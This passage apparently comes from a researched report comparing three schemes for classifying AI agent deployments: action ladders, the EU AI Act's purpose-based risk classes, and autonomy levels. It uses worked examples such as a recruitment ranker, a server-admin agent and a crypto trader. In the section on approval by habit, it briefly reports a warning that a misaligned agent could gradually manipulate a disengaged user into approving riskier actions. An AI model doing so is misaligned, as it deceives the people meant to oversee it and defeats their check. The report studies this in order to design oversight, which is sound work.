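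This makes the risk class depend heavily on marketing. Two providers could sell the same agent, one as an assistant for any office task and the other strictly for managing calendars, and only the first might be high-risk. The difference in marketing is some indication of potential harm, because customers are more likely to use the first agent on job applications. But if a customer uses it only for calendars, it is still classed as high-risk even though it poses no more danger than the second.

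Customers can also change a system's purpose. If a company puts a system that isn't high-risk to a high-risk use, the company can take on the provider's duties.

Human involvement has no effect on whether a system falls under Annex III because, according to the draft, it doesn't change what the system is for. It can matter for the exemption, but only as evidence that the system performs a narrow or preparatory task, or only improves work a person has already finished. Adding a required human check isn't enough to qualify a system for the exemption.

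The draft also covers agents that split a job between components. Suppose one agent extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with a job description and a third produces a shortlist. The first might be exempt on its own, but the European Commission would classify the three together because their linked actions serve one high-risk purpose. A component remains eligible for the exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't structure or supply outputs that materially influence the decision.

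This rule covers some dangerous combinations that consequence ladders can miss, but only if the components serve a listed purpose. The ability to leak private files by fetching web pages doesn't make an agent high-risk if its purpose is general research.

### Dates, and the status of the guidelines

The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted final guidelines as of 5 December 2026. The Act required it to issue them by 2 February, but the draft came out three and a half months late. The consultation on the draft ended on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

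The high-risk rules themselves do not apply yet. The July amendments postponed them:

| Route | Original date | Revised date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason was a delay in writing the technical standards that describe how providers can comply. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had come out, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service that was updated that month.

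The postponement lets researchers compare harm from Annex III uses with harm from other uses before the high-risk duties take effect in December 2027. Any difference they find will partly reflect other laws and early preparation, but the Act will affect it much less than it will later.

### Where tools and autonomy enter the law

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover them, but calls the Commission's thinking about agents "only preliminary". The definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, so it covers both chatbots and agents without putting them in different classes.

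The European Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII when it designates a model as having systemic risk, and it notes that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The maker of a designated model must manage its risks, including those from autonomous capabilities and use in agents.

But this test applies to the model, not to each deployment, so the model has the same status in the accounts department's chatbot as in its invoice agent.

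When the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, Article 7 requires it to take into account how autonomously the systems act, whether a person can override them, how widely people use them, what harm they have already caused and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. These criteria cover much of what a consequence tier or an autonomy level measures. However, they help the Commission decide what goes on the list, and a provider doesn't apply them to its own system.

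The Act's standard for reversibility is also stricter than that of the Reversibility Classes. Under Article 7, an outcome that harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. A discriminatory rejection would therefore not count as easily reversible, even if the company could change the applicant's status from "rejected" back to "under review" in seconds.

The Commission can add uses this way only within the eight existing areas. Administering an ordinary company's servers falls outside all of them, so classifying it as high-risk would probably take new legislation, even if agents doing this work had already wiped many servers.

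### One agent ranking applicants

Suppose a company uses an agent to rank job applicants. The agent can read CVs from a folder, compare them with the job description, and give a recruiter a list of the best five. It can't send mail or change any records, so a classification based on actions would put it in the lowest tier.

The company first has to check whether the Act prohibits what the agent does. Ranking applicants by qualifications isn't prohibited, though inferring their emotions from video interviews could be. The product route doesn't apply because the agent isn't part of a regulated product. But Annex III covers AI for recruitment, including systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the second route applies.

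The exemption doesn't cover the agent, so it is high-risk. Ranking applicants requires a value judgement, so it isn't a narrow procedural task, and it is part of the assessment rather than preparation for it. The agent also evaluates personal aspects of the applicants, which probably makes it a profiling system, and profiling systems can't be exempt.

The recruiter's ability to ignore the list doesn't change the classification. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example, in which recruiters may override the rankings, and still classifies the system as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. It warns that the system might rank women or people with disabilities too low.

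A small change to an agent's task can change its classification, even if its tools stay the same. An agent that only produces text would be exempt if it wrote a job description from qualifications chosen by a recruiter. It would be high-risk if it chose the qualifications itself, because those requirements influence who can get the job.

### The same agent administering servers

The company now gives the agent an administrator's account on its servers. The agent can install updates, change settings, restart services and delete data, including the backups. This deployment belongs near the top of a ladder of actions.

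The Act's prohibitions and product route don't apply to an ordinary retailer's server agent. The closest entry in Annex III is critical infrastructure, which includes digital infrastructure. Under the draft guidelines, that entry applies only if the system is a safety component and an EU country has formally identified the organisation using it as critical. The agent meets neither condition, so it isn't high-risk. Transparency duties may apply if it chats with the IT staff, but they don't prevent it from deleting the wrong database.

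Even at a cloud provider that does count as critical, the agent would probably not be classed as high-risk. The European Commission would count a system as a safety component here only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. A system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre qualifies, but systems that manage support tickets, optimise the network or are used solely for cybersecurity do not.

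The July amendments, which postdate the draft guidelines, may change this answer in some cases. They state that any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component. A server agent at a critical cloud provider might then qualify if it could shut down a service that hospitals depend on. The final guidelines will have to specify how direct the danger must be.

All this assumes that the provider sells the agent specifically for server administration. If the provider sells it as an assistant for any task, including recruitment, the agent could be high-risk on the retailer's servers too. The reason would be that someone might use it to rank applicants, not that it has an administrator's account.

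### Why sort by purpose

Sorting by purpose protects people from harms that can't be identified from a list of an agent's tools and permissions. An applicant who loses a job because of a biased ranking is harmed even though the agent changed nothing outside the conversation. The European Commission justifies the recruitment entry on the grounds that hiring is the main way into the labour market, and that employers have more power than applicants and know much more.

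Providers can also know the purpose before a sale. They have to classify a system before they put it on the market, when they may have no idea which tools a customer will connect to it. With an open standard such as MCP, a customer can give an agent access to a new database or payment service long after buying it. A class based on tools would have to change with every connection, while a class based on purpose can stay the same. (This stability is less helpful if the new tool is what makes the agent dangerous.)

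A provider also cannot lower the class by adding a nominal human check. A scheme that gives credit for human approval requires someone to check whether the approval is meaningful, but under the Act the system stays high-risk and meaningful oversight becomes one of the provider's duties. This is probably the Act's clearest advantage over sorting by autonomy.

### What purpose leaves out

The obvious objection to sorting by intended purpose is that the high-risk class excludes a server agent that can destroy a company's data in minutes but includes a deployment that can only return a list of names.

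This isn't simply an oversight, because the exemption in Article 6(3) refers to significant risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and a retailer that loses its sales records has mainly lost property. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" does include serious harm to property, but Annex III isn't a list of the ways a business can lose money, so it would be surprising if it predicted such losses well. The Act's classes would probably do worse than consequence tiers in a study that measured harm in dollars, and better in one that counted unfair decisions about people.

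A less obvious objection is that the Act was designed for products that stay much the same after sale. Nannini and colleagues cite earlier legal research according to which the Act's assumptions of distinct products, static risks and fixed roles are harder to maintain when systems adapt, delegate work and act through chains of tools. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

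They also argue that a provider's first compliance task should be to list all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Which laws apply depends on the field the agent works in, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. The agent's architecture reveals little about this, because most agents have a similar one.

Their recruitment agent shows how much such a list can add. It screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection e-mails. Scheduling an interview most clearly changes something outside the agent, so it would be the main concern on a ladder. Under the Act, though, the agent is high-risk because it screens CVs and ranks candidates. A list of both the actions and the people they affect would cover both concerns.

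In the same exercise, their accounting agent, which checks invoices and triggers payments, is subject to data-protection duties. It becomes high-risk only if it assesses people's creditworthiness, so its power to trigger payments doesn't affect its class. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, might apply to a coding agent if its code ends up in such a product.

The argument is convincing as compliance advice, since you can't tell from a purpose such as "IT support" whether an agent can delete the backups. It doesn't show that the Act should replace its classes with consequence tiers, because purpose still determines the class in this scheme, while actions determine which other laws and safeguards are relevant. A list the provider makes before the sale also covers only the tools the provider knows about. If a customer later connects the agent to a bank account,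 somebody has to update the list, and the customer is the one who knows about the connection.

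## Autonomy levels, which sort by the human's role

Autonomy levels sort AI deployments by the role the deployer gives a person, such as approving an agent's payments from a bank account. The lowest level usually describes software that helps a person who stays in charge, and the highest describes software that works with nobody involved.

### From undersea vehicles to cars

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Their scale had ten levels, from a human who does the whole job to a computer that does it and decides whether to tell the human. The scale was meant for designers who had to divide the work.

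Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the single scale into four, for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The mailbox reader would score high on the first and zero on the last. The paper judges a design mainly by its effect on human performance, and treats the harm that decisions and actions could cause as a secondary criterion, separate from the level.

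Carmakers and regulators know the idea from the six driving levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Levels 1 and 2, the system helps with steering or speed while a human drives and watches the road. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must take over when needed. A Level 4 system handles its own failures under the conditions it was built for, and a Level 5 system can drive anywhere a human could. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) says the levels are meant to clarify the driver's role, help lawmakers define the scope of rules, support technical specifications and make communication easier. It calls them "descriptive and informative rather than normative".

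Predicting crashes isn't on that list, and the levels would be poorly suited to it. The standard lists the conditions a system can handle, such as certain roads or speeds, separately from its level, as its "operational design domain". A slow Level 4 shuttle on a closed campus can do less damage than a Level 2 car on a motorway.

### The five user roles

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang name each level after the role left to the user, who may be a person or another agent.

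| Level | User's role | Who plans | Who acts | What the user can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user | The user, with help from the agent on request | Anything, since the agent acts only when asked or after approval |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both | Both, often on separate tasks | Any of the agent's work, by taking it over |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | The agent | The current step, by pausing the agent and asking for changes |
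| L4 | Approver | The agent | The agent | Actions that need approval |
| L5 | Observer | The agent | The agent | Only the whole agent, with an emergency off-switch |

The paper's example is an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI. At L1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At L2, the two divide the work, and at L3, the agent does the research but asks which topics to explore further. At L4, it chooses its own datasets and interrupts the user only for things like a password, and at L5, it just delivers a finished report.

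An L3 agent writing a report asks the user what kind they want, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve or reject it. The invoice agent that plans its own work but waits for a clerk to approve each payment is therefore L4.

### Autonomy as a design choice

All five versions of the research agent use the same model, tools and computer. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and its environment.

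This is convincing up to a point. A developer can make a capable agent stop and ask, but removing the stops doesn't make a weak agent competent. Someone can still deploy the weak agent at L5, so its level shows how much supervision it gets rather than how much it needs.

Feng and colleagues would use the levels in autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. Other developers could then see how the agent behaves before connecting their own agents to it.

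A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, though renewal may be quick if the change is minor. The certificate therefore covers the action space, which the autonomy level leaves out. This makes the certificate more informative but harder to keep current when customers add tools through MCP after the sale.

A more serious problem is that the proposed test of autonomy measures how much help an agent needs to do a task, whereas a certificate should guarantee that the agent waits for permission. Testers first run the agent with no user and rate it L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. Otherwise they add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds. An agent that pays the wrong supplier without asking has failed its task, so testers could rate it below L5 even though nobody had a chance to stop the payment.

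### Scoring autonomy from code

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspect the software that connects the model to its tools, without running the agent. They score five attributes, two for impact and three for oversight, each at one of three levels.

| Attribute | Least autonomous | Most autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
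| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | No set end to the interactions |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | No logs |

Code inspection was tried on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. AutoGen's `human_input_mode` setting can be "always", "terminate" or "never", so a reviewer can sometimes learn the human's role from this setting alone. Inspection is also inexpensive, and the agent can't do any harm during the test because it isn't running.

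Two of the applications show the value of counting impact as well as oversight, as the method does. AutoTx never consults its user, but it has only preconfigured tools and works in a container, a closed-off environment that protects the host machine. GPT-Academic can run arbitrary code with access to the machine, although it always consults its user. AutoTx is more autonomous if only the human's role counts, but GPT-Academic scores higher on both measures of impact.

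The impact scores are still too crude to replace a consequence tier, because a preconfigured tool gets the middle score for actions whether it searches the web or pays suppliers.

Three researchers scored each of the ten applications. Their agreement was 0.65 for the human's role but only 0.30 for actions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cihon and colleagues explain that the possible actions are hard to trace because developers can add their own tools or a second framework. The sample is small, but the result is a point in favour of autonomy levels, since a classification can't predict much if assessors disagree about the class.

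Even when people agree on a setting, it may not reflect how much the human oversees. In some AutoGen applications, one agent talks to the user while several others work without asking anyone. The code provides for a human in the loop, but that person may see very little of what happens.

### The argument that risk grows as people give up control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its levels on how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, then picks tools and their inputs, then decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

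They assess 14 values at these levels, using research literature, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They find that risks to safety, security and privacy rise with autonomy, while for other values, such as efficiency, more autonomy brings benefits as well as risks. On security, they reason that developers can block an agent from contacting outsiders at the first four levels because they control the code it can use. An agent that writes its own code could open a route that no developer foresaw.

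Mitchell and colleagues describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues recommend keeping agents semi-autonomous, with some human control.

The false alarm shows why a human check can matter, but a single case can't establish how risk changes from one level to the next, and the analysis includes no harm rates. The scale also combines the model's control over the program with the size of its action space, although the two can vary separately. Letting a model write and run new code increases both. Likewise, the warning that an agent could drain a bank account depends on the agent having access to the account. Some of the risk attributed to autonomy therefore comes from what the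 agent can reach.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, similarly states that more autonomous systems have all the risks of less autonomous ones, plus others. This is plausible if everything else is equal, but deployments at different levels usually also differ in their tools and tasks.

### What a level can predict

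Splitting the probability of harm into two factors shows what an autonomy level contributes:

expected harm per action = error rate × share of errors that nobody stops × average harm

The level mainly affects the middle factor. In the earlier payments example, one payment in a thousand is wrong and each error costs $21,000. If a clerk catches 80% of the errors, the expected harm is $4.20 per payment. Without the clerk it is $21, so moving from L4 to L5 multiplies the expected harm by five. For one agent doing one job, this is a strong argument that autonomy predicts harm.

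Comparing different agents is much harder. Suppose an L5 agent that sorts files also makes one mistake in a thousand, and each mistake costs $5 to fix. Its expected harm is half a cent per action, 1/840 of the supervised invoice agent's. The clerk would have to catch about 99.98% of wrong payments to make the invoice agent's expected harm as low. These figures are invented, but any classification that leaves out what an error can affect will have this problem.

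Autonomy has some effect on the size of the damage. An agent that nobody interrupts can repeat a mistake a thousand times or build later steps on an early error. The autonomy level may therefore help predict how long a failure lasts, though it doesn't indicate whose money or data is involved.

Incident collections might show less severe harm from more autonomous agents if developers are cautious about where they deploy them. Feng and colleagues consider L1 suitable for high-stakes expert work and L4 for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions, and suggest that L5 may be justifiable in a closed environment. If developers followed this advice, the most autonomous agents would work where they could do the least damage. Removing a human check from any one agent would still make it more dangerous.

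Human involvement can also add errors. Feng and colleagues mention cases where the information is so complex that a user's intervention makes the result worse. This is probably uncommon in paying invoices, but it means a lower autonomy level isn't always safer.

### Approval by habit

An approval step stops errors only if the person checks each action before approving it. Feng and colleagues warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" at L4, and add that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's might exploit this by gradually getting a disengaged user to approve riskier actions.

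Psychologists studied this kind of inattention long before language models. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. Some worked without an aid, and the others had one of three. The first aid only diagnosed faults, the second also listed the steps to fix them, and the third carried out those steps if the student confirmed its diagnosis and plan.

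Automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice without proper checking, appeared whatever the degree of automation, although the researchers had expected people to check less carefully when using the more automated aids. Other experiments had different results. In a study cited by Manzey and colleagues, an aid that recommended a response to ice on the aircraft misled pilots more easily than one that only identified the icing.

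In two earlier experiments with the life-support task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of them had not checked it properly, and the tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail. People who approve a very reliable agent's actions rarely see it fail.

If clerks let through wrong payments at those two rates, the invoice agent's expected harm would be $4.41 per payment in one office and $15.75 in the other, even though both offices would have an L4 agent. Clerks may behave differently from students in a simulator, and only logs of real use can show how carefully people approve what today's agents propose. But the experiments suggest that human approval doesn't provide a fixed amount of protection.

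The driving levels have the same limitation by design. The 2021 edition, published jointly with the standards body ISO as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, defines a person's role as the one the system's design expects. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and the system is still Level 1. This keeps the definition stable, but someone trying to predict crashes would want to know whether the driver was watching the road.

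In a reply to fellow human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of automation levels may not describe well how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face.

### Combining levels with other measures

Defenders of autonomy levels can reply that hardly anyone proposed using them alone. Parasuraman and colleagues considered the harm an action could cause separately, SAE International separates the driving conditions from the level, and Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and access to tools as two different ways to control an agent. This answers the criticism that the levels are badly designed, but it also means accepting that an autonomy level alone is an incomplete guide to harm.

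In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) proposes six levels modelled on the scale for automated driving, but concedes that "autonomy alone doesn't determine risk". Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, suggests a matrix of autonomy and capability. For an agent that handles money, the matrix might require approval of each transaction at Level 1, limits on batches at Level 2, and limits on amounts and recipients at Level 3. He questions whether any AI should have Level 4 autonomy over financial transactions.

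The same level number can mean different things in different schemes. A person still approves important actions at Feng and colleagues' L4, but at Reavis's Level 4 people only watch for anomalies and step in when they see one. A rule that allowed agents "up to Level 4" would therefore let them take important actions without approval under Reavis's scale but not under Feng and colleagues'.

Reavis also asks whether an agent should have a single level, a question that also applies to consequence tiers. A separate level for each kind of action would describe the invoice agent better than a single L4, since its searches don't need a clerk. But the operator would first have to list the agent's actions and decide which are serious enough to need approval, as they would to assign a consequence tier.

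## Eight deployments sorted by each scheme

The table shows how the ladder of actions, the AI Act and the five autonomy levels each classify eight deployments, ranging from a chatbot without tools to an AI trader that nobody monitors. The placements are this report's own. No regulator or court has ruled on these systems, and different assumptions would change some of the placements.

The ladder's rungs are text (1), reversible changes (2), external or financial actions (3) and irreversible actions (4).

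| Deployment | Ladder | AI Act | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot without tools | 1: it only returns text | Transparency: it converses with a person | L1: it responds only when the user writes |
| Tool that ranks job applicants | 1: it only returns a list | High-risk: Annex III covers recruitment | L1: the recruiter asks for the list and decides what to do with it |
| Read-only assistant over patient records | 1: it can't change a record | Transparency: it answers a clinician's questions | L1: it searches only on request |
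| Coding agent in a sealed sandbox | 2: the operator can reset everything it changes | Transparency: it talks to a developer | L5: nobody steps in before it finishes |
| Coding agent with production database credentials | 4: it can permanently delete live business data | Transparency: it talks to a developer | L4: a developer approves commands that change data |
| Refund agent with a spending cap | 3: it pays out money | Transparency: it talks to customers | L4: an employee approves refunds above the cap |
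| Unattended cryptocurrency trader | 4: nobody can recall the coins it sends | Everything else: it converses with nobody | L5: the owner can only switch it off |
| Agent that e-mails people outside the company | 3: its messages leave the company | Transparency: it corresponds with people | L5: it sends without approval |

### What the placements assume

On the ladder, each deployment is on the rung of its riskiest action. A sent e-mail is irreversible in the strict sense, but the common ladder treats it as an external action, so the e-mail agent is on rung 3. The trader holds the keys to a wallet and can send coins to any address. If it could only buy and sell on one exchange, it would be on rung 3 with the refund agent. The production coding agent can delete the backups too, but it can't send data outside the company.

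For the AI Act, the table ranks high-risk systems first, then systems with transparency duties, then everything else. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), final since July, likewise treat transparency risk as one of the Act's four risk categories. Still, the order is a simplification, because a duty to disclose that something is an AI is weak evidence of how dangerous it is.

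The guidelines list AI companions, coding agents, and agents that manage correspondence or make purchases among the systems with this duty. They exclude exchanges between machines whose output isn't meant to reach a person. The duty doesn't cover the trader, assuming its owner sets it up through a settings file and afterwards only reads a log.

The records assistant finds and summarises notes, and its provider doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment. The production coding agent works for an ordinary retailer, so the entry for critical infrastructure doesn't apply.

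The autonomy levels depend on where the task begins and ends. The ranking tool is L5 if its task is to produce a ranking, because the recruiter plays no part in producing it, but L1 if the task is to fill a vacancy. The table uses the larger task.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, which for the refund agent would be the customer. The table uses the employee's role instead, because a customer who wants money back is a poor check on whether the company should pay it.

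### Counting the disagreements

Eight deployments make 28 pairs. Two schemes rank a pair in opposite order if each puts a different member higher. They can't separate a pair if at least one of them puts both members in the same class.

| Schemes | Same order | Opposite order | Can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder and AI Act | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Ladder and autonomy levels | 16 | 3 | 9 |
| AI Act and autonomy levels | 0 | 9 | 19 |

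The ladder and the Act don't put any pair of deployments in the same order. The disagreement is smaller than that suggests, because six of the eight deployments have the same transparency duties, so the Act separates only 13 of the 28 pairs. All 13 include the ranking tool or the trader. The ladder ties three of them and reverses the other ten.

These counts depend on the assumptions. If the trader had a chat window, it would move into the transparency category, and the ladder and the Act would differ on five pairs instead of ten. If the trader stayed as it is but the records assistant were a high-risk medical device, the two schemes would differ on 14 pairs.

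The seemingly much better agreement between the ladder and the autonomy levels comes mostly from comparing the three text-only tools with the five agents. Those comparisons account for 15 of the 16 pairs that both schemes order the same way. Among the ten pairs of agents, the schemes order only one the same way (the refund agent below the trader), order three in opposite ways and can't separate six. So for an operator who already knows that a system is more than a text tool, its autonomy level is a poor substitute for its rung.

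Eight hand-picked deployments can't show how often the schemes disagree across all AI in use. A company with fifty chatbots and one payment agent would find far fewer reversals.

### The largest inversions

The ladder and the Act differ most on the ranking tool and the trader. The ranking tool is three rungs below the trader on the ladder but two categories above it under the Act. The ladder counts only what the software changes directly, and a ranking changes nothing until a recruiter acts on it. The Act protects the applicant no matter who carries out the rejection. The trader can empty its owner's wallet, but Annex III doesn't list trading with one's own money. The European Commission describes that list as exhaustive, so a large possible loss doesn't put the trader on it.

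The same reversal occurs in recruitment. In the European Commission's worked examples, a system that acknowledges applications by e-mail and one that arranges interviews through the company's calendar are both exempt from high-risk status. Both act outside the conversation, while the ranking tool, which is high-risk, does not.

The ranking tool and the trader are also the largest inversion between the Act and the autonomy levels, though for a different reason. The ranking tool is at L1 because the recruiter controls the decision, but that control does not lower its classification under the Act. Whether the control should count depends on how freely recruiters depart from the list. The European Commission is sceptical of human review in a similar example, a tool for background checks. The process formally includes such review, but an employer may exclude candidates the tool has flagged before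 a caseworker opens their files.

The two coding agents show the largest reversal between the ladder and the autonomy levels. The sandboxed agent has more autonomy, but the production agent can do far more damage. IMDA's example of a software engineering agent contains a similar reversal. One version can search and read any file by itself but can't write to any. Another can browse the web and modify files, but needs approval at each step or has to follow a fixed procedure.

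This reversal is probably common, because cautious developers keep approval steps for the agents that could do the most damage. A low autonomy level may therefore mean that someone considered the agent dangerous.

### Changing one fact at a time

Each row below changes one fact about a deployment and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change | Ladder | AI Act | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records assistant can also edit notes, and the system keeps the old versions | 1 → 2 | No change | No change |
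| The production database gets tested backups that the coding agent can't touch | 4 → 2 | No change | No change |
| The production coding agent no longer waits for approval | No change | No change | L4 → L5 |
| The records assistant runs through the night without a clinician | No change | No change | L1 → L5 |
| The provider now offers the records assistant for suggesting diagnoses | No change | Transparency → high-risk | No change |
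| The ranking tool ranks vacancies for applicants instead | No change | High-risk → everything else | No change |
| The companion takes voice calls and infers the caller's mood | No change | Transparency → high-risk | No change |
| The refund cap rises from $100 to $10,000 | No change | No change | No change |

Each of the first seven changes alters a deployment's classification under exactly one scheme. The new permission changes what the agent can do, and the backups change what the company can undo. Only the ladder measures these. Removing a person changes only the autonomy level.

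Removing an approval step may change little if the approval was a formality. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues, for example, that an L4 agent that can earn revenue once its user gives a simple approval poses similar risks to an L5 agent that earns revenue alone.

Approval can also affect a duty under the Act without affecting the class. If an employee properly reviews each message from the e-mail agent and sends it as the real correspondent, the European Commission wouldn't require the message to disclose that an AI wrote it. The possibility of a review isn't enough. Transparency duties would still apply to the agent because it converses with the employee.

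A change of purpose can move a deployment into a different class without any new tools. Using the records assistant for diagnosis makes it high-risk if that purpose makes it a medical device, as Nannini and colleagues explain, and if the device needs an independent assessment. The ranking tool leaves the high-risk class if it ranks vacancies and shows the result only to the candidate. The European Commission places such a tool outside the recruitment entry, even if it runs on the same model and reads the same CVs. The tool has no transparency duty either, because it only returns a list and the Commission doesn't count recommender systems as interacting directly with people.

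The companion's classification depends on what it uses to judge a person's mood. According to the European Commission, text-based companions aren't specifically high-risk, but one that infers emotions from a voice or video call could be. The way somebody types counts as biometric data, but the content of the message doesn't. A companion that detected sadness from keystrokes could therefore be high-risk, while one that detected it from the words would not be, even though both can only reply.

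The last row is the most troubling for anyone who wants to predict losses from a deployment's class. The largest refund that the agent can pay alone is now a hundred times as large, but the agent's class is the same under every scheme. The agent still pays out money and serves customers, and an employee still approves refunds above the cap, though far fewer refunds will now need approval. Replacing the model with one that makes ten times as many mistakes wouldn't change the class under any scheme either.

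Real updates often change several facts at once. If the ranking tool starts e-mailing rejections to low-ranked applicants without asking anyone, it goes from rung 1 to rung 3 and from L1 to L5. It is high-risk under the Act both before and after the change.

### What each scheme needs to know

| Scheme | Information needed | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Tools, permissions, the systems they reach, and whether someone can undo the changes | The operator, with help from the owners of the connected systems | When someone connects the tools, and after every change to them |
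| AI Act | Intended purpose, whether the system profiles or converses with people, and whether it is part of a regulated product | The provider | Before the sale, and again if the purpose changes |
| Autonomy levels | Who plans, which actions wait for a person, and what that person can stop | Whoever configures the agent, sometimes the user | At setup, and whenever someone changes the settings |

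A company that sells a platform for building any kind of agent will find it hard to answer the Act's questions before the sale. Nannini and colleagues say it may have to either exclude high-risk uses, both in its contracts and by technical means, or design for the most demanding class it can foresee.

Even a clearly stated purpose may not determine an agent's class. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, considers it an open question whether a provider can avoid high-risk status by describing a purpose outside Annex III, or whether authorities may look at how people use the agent. If authorities may consider use, some of the information needed to classify the agent doesn't exist until after the sale, and the customer has it.

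The transparency guidelines set a default for missing information. When a provider can't tell whether an agent will interact with people, the European Commission wants the provider to build it to disclose that it is an AI wherever interaction is reasonably likely. The Reversibility Classes similarly put unrecognised tools in the worst class. Both defaults are cautious, but adding an unneeded line of disclosure is much less disruptive than stopping an agent to wait for unneeded approval.

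The information needed to place a deployment on the ladder may be split between companies. IMDA warns that an organisation using an outside vendor's agent may have limited visibility into how the agent operates and processes data. The vendor may not know whether the customer has working backups. If so, neither company alone can tell whether a deletion would be reversible.

An autonomy level can change from one task to the next. In the L4 example in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user specifies which actions need approval before submitting a request. If the agent has to recognise consequential actions itself, nobody can be sure beforehand when it will ask for approval, and the paper lists this as an open problem.

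A company that builds an agent for its own use is both the agent's provider and its deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. It can therefore answer the questions in all three schemes before it first runs the agent. A company that buys an agent has to get the intended purpose from the vendor, check the tools and permissions in its own systems, and ask its staff which approvals they have switched off.

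## Tests of whether tools can be sorted consistently

Two people who have all the information a scheme asks for may still put the same deployment in different classes. If this happens often, the class can't predict much, because it partly depends on who did the sorting.

Mistakes quickly weaken a tier. In the invented figures used earlier, payments went wrong about 17 times as often as text-only tasks. Suppose that both tiers handle equally many tasks and that each assessor randomly puts some share of deployments in the wrong tier:

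| Share misplaced | How often two assessors agree | Kappa | Apparent ratio of incident rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 16.7 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.64 | 5.9 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one class is very common. If two people each label a random 90% of tools harmless, they will agree on about 82% of the tools by chance.

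Agreement is necessary for prediction but doesn't guarantee it. Everyone can agree on which tools have names beginning with A.

### A blind test of a coarse sorting

The best evidence that people can sort tools by consequence comes from a very simple version of the task. Stein had a language model sort 177,436 MCP tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent. People with graduate degrees in machine learning then labelled samples of 100 without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7.

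The test shows that people can tell reading from acting fairly reliably. But the "action" class includes both editing a file and sending cryptocurrency, so the test supports only this lowest distinction on the scale.

Agreement was much worse on whether a tool works in a narrow environment, such as one company's service, or an open one, such as a web browser. The people matched the model 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.3. This is a problem for consequence tiers, because a tool that controls a browser can do far more than one that looks up tickets.

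### The Reversibility Classes registry

Sorting tools into the five Reversibility Classes, which run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), requires finer judgements. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. They drafted the labels with AI assistance, putting 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4.

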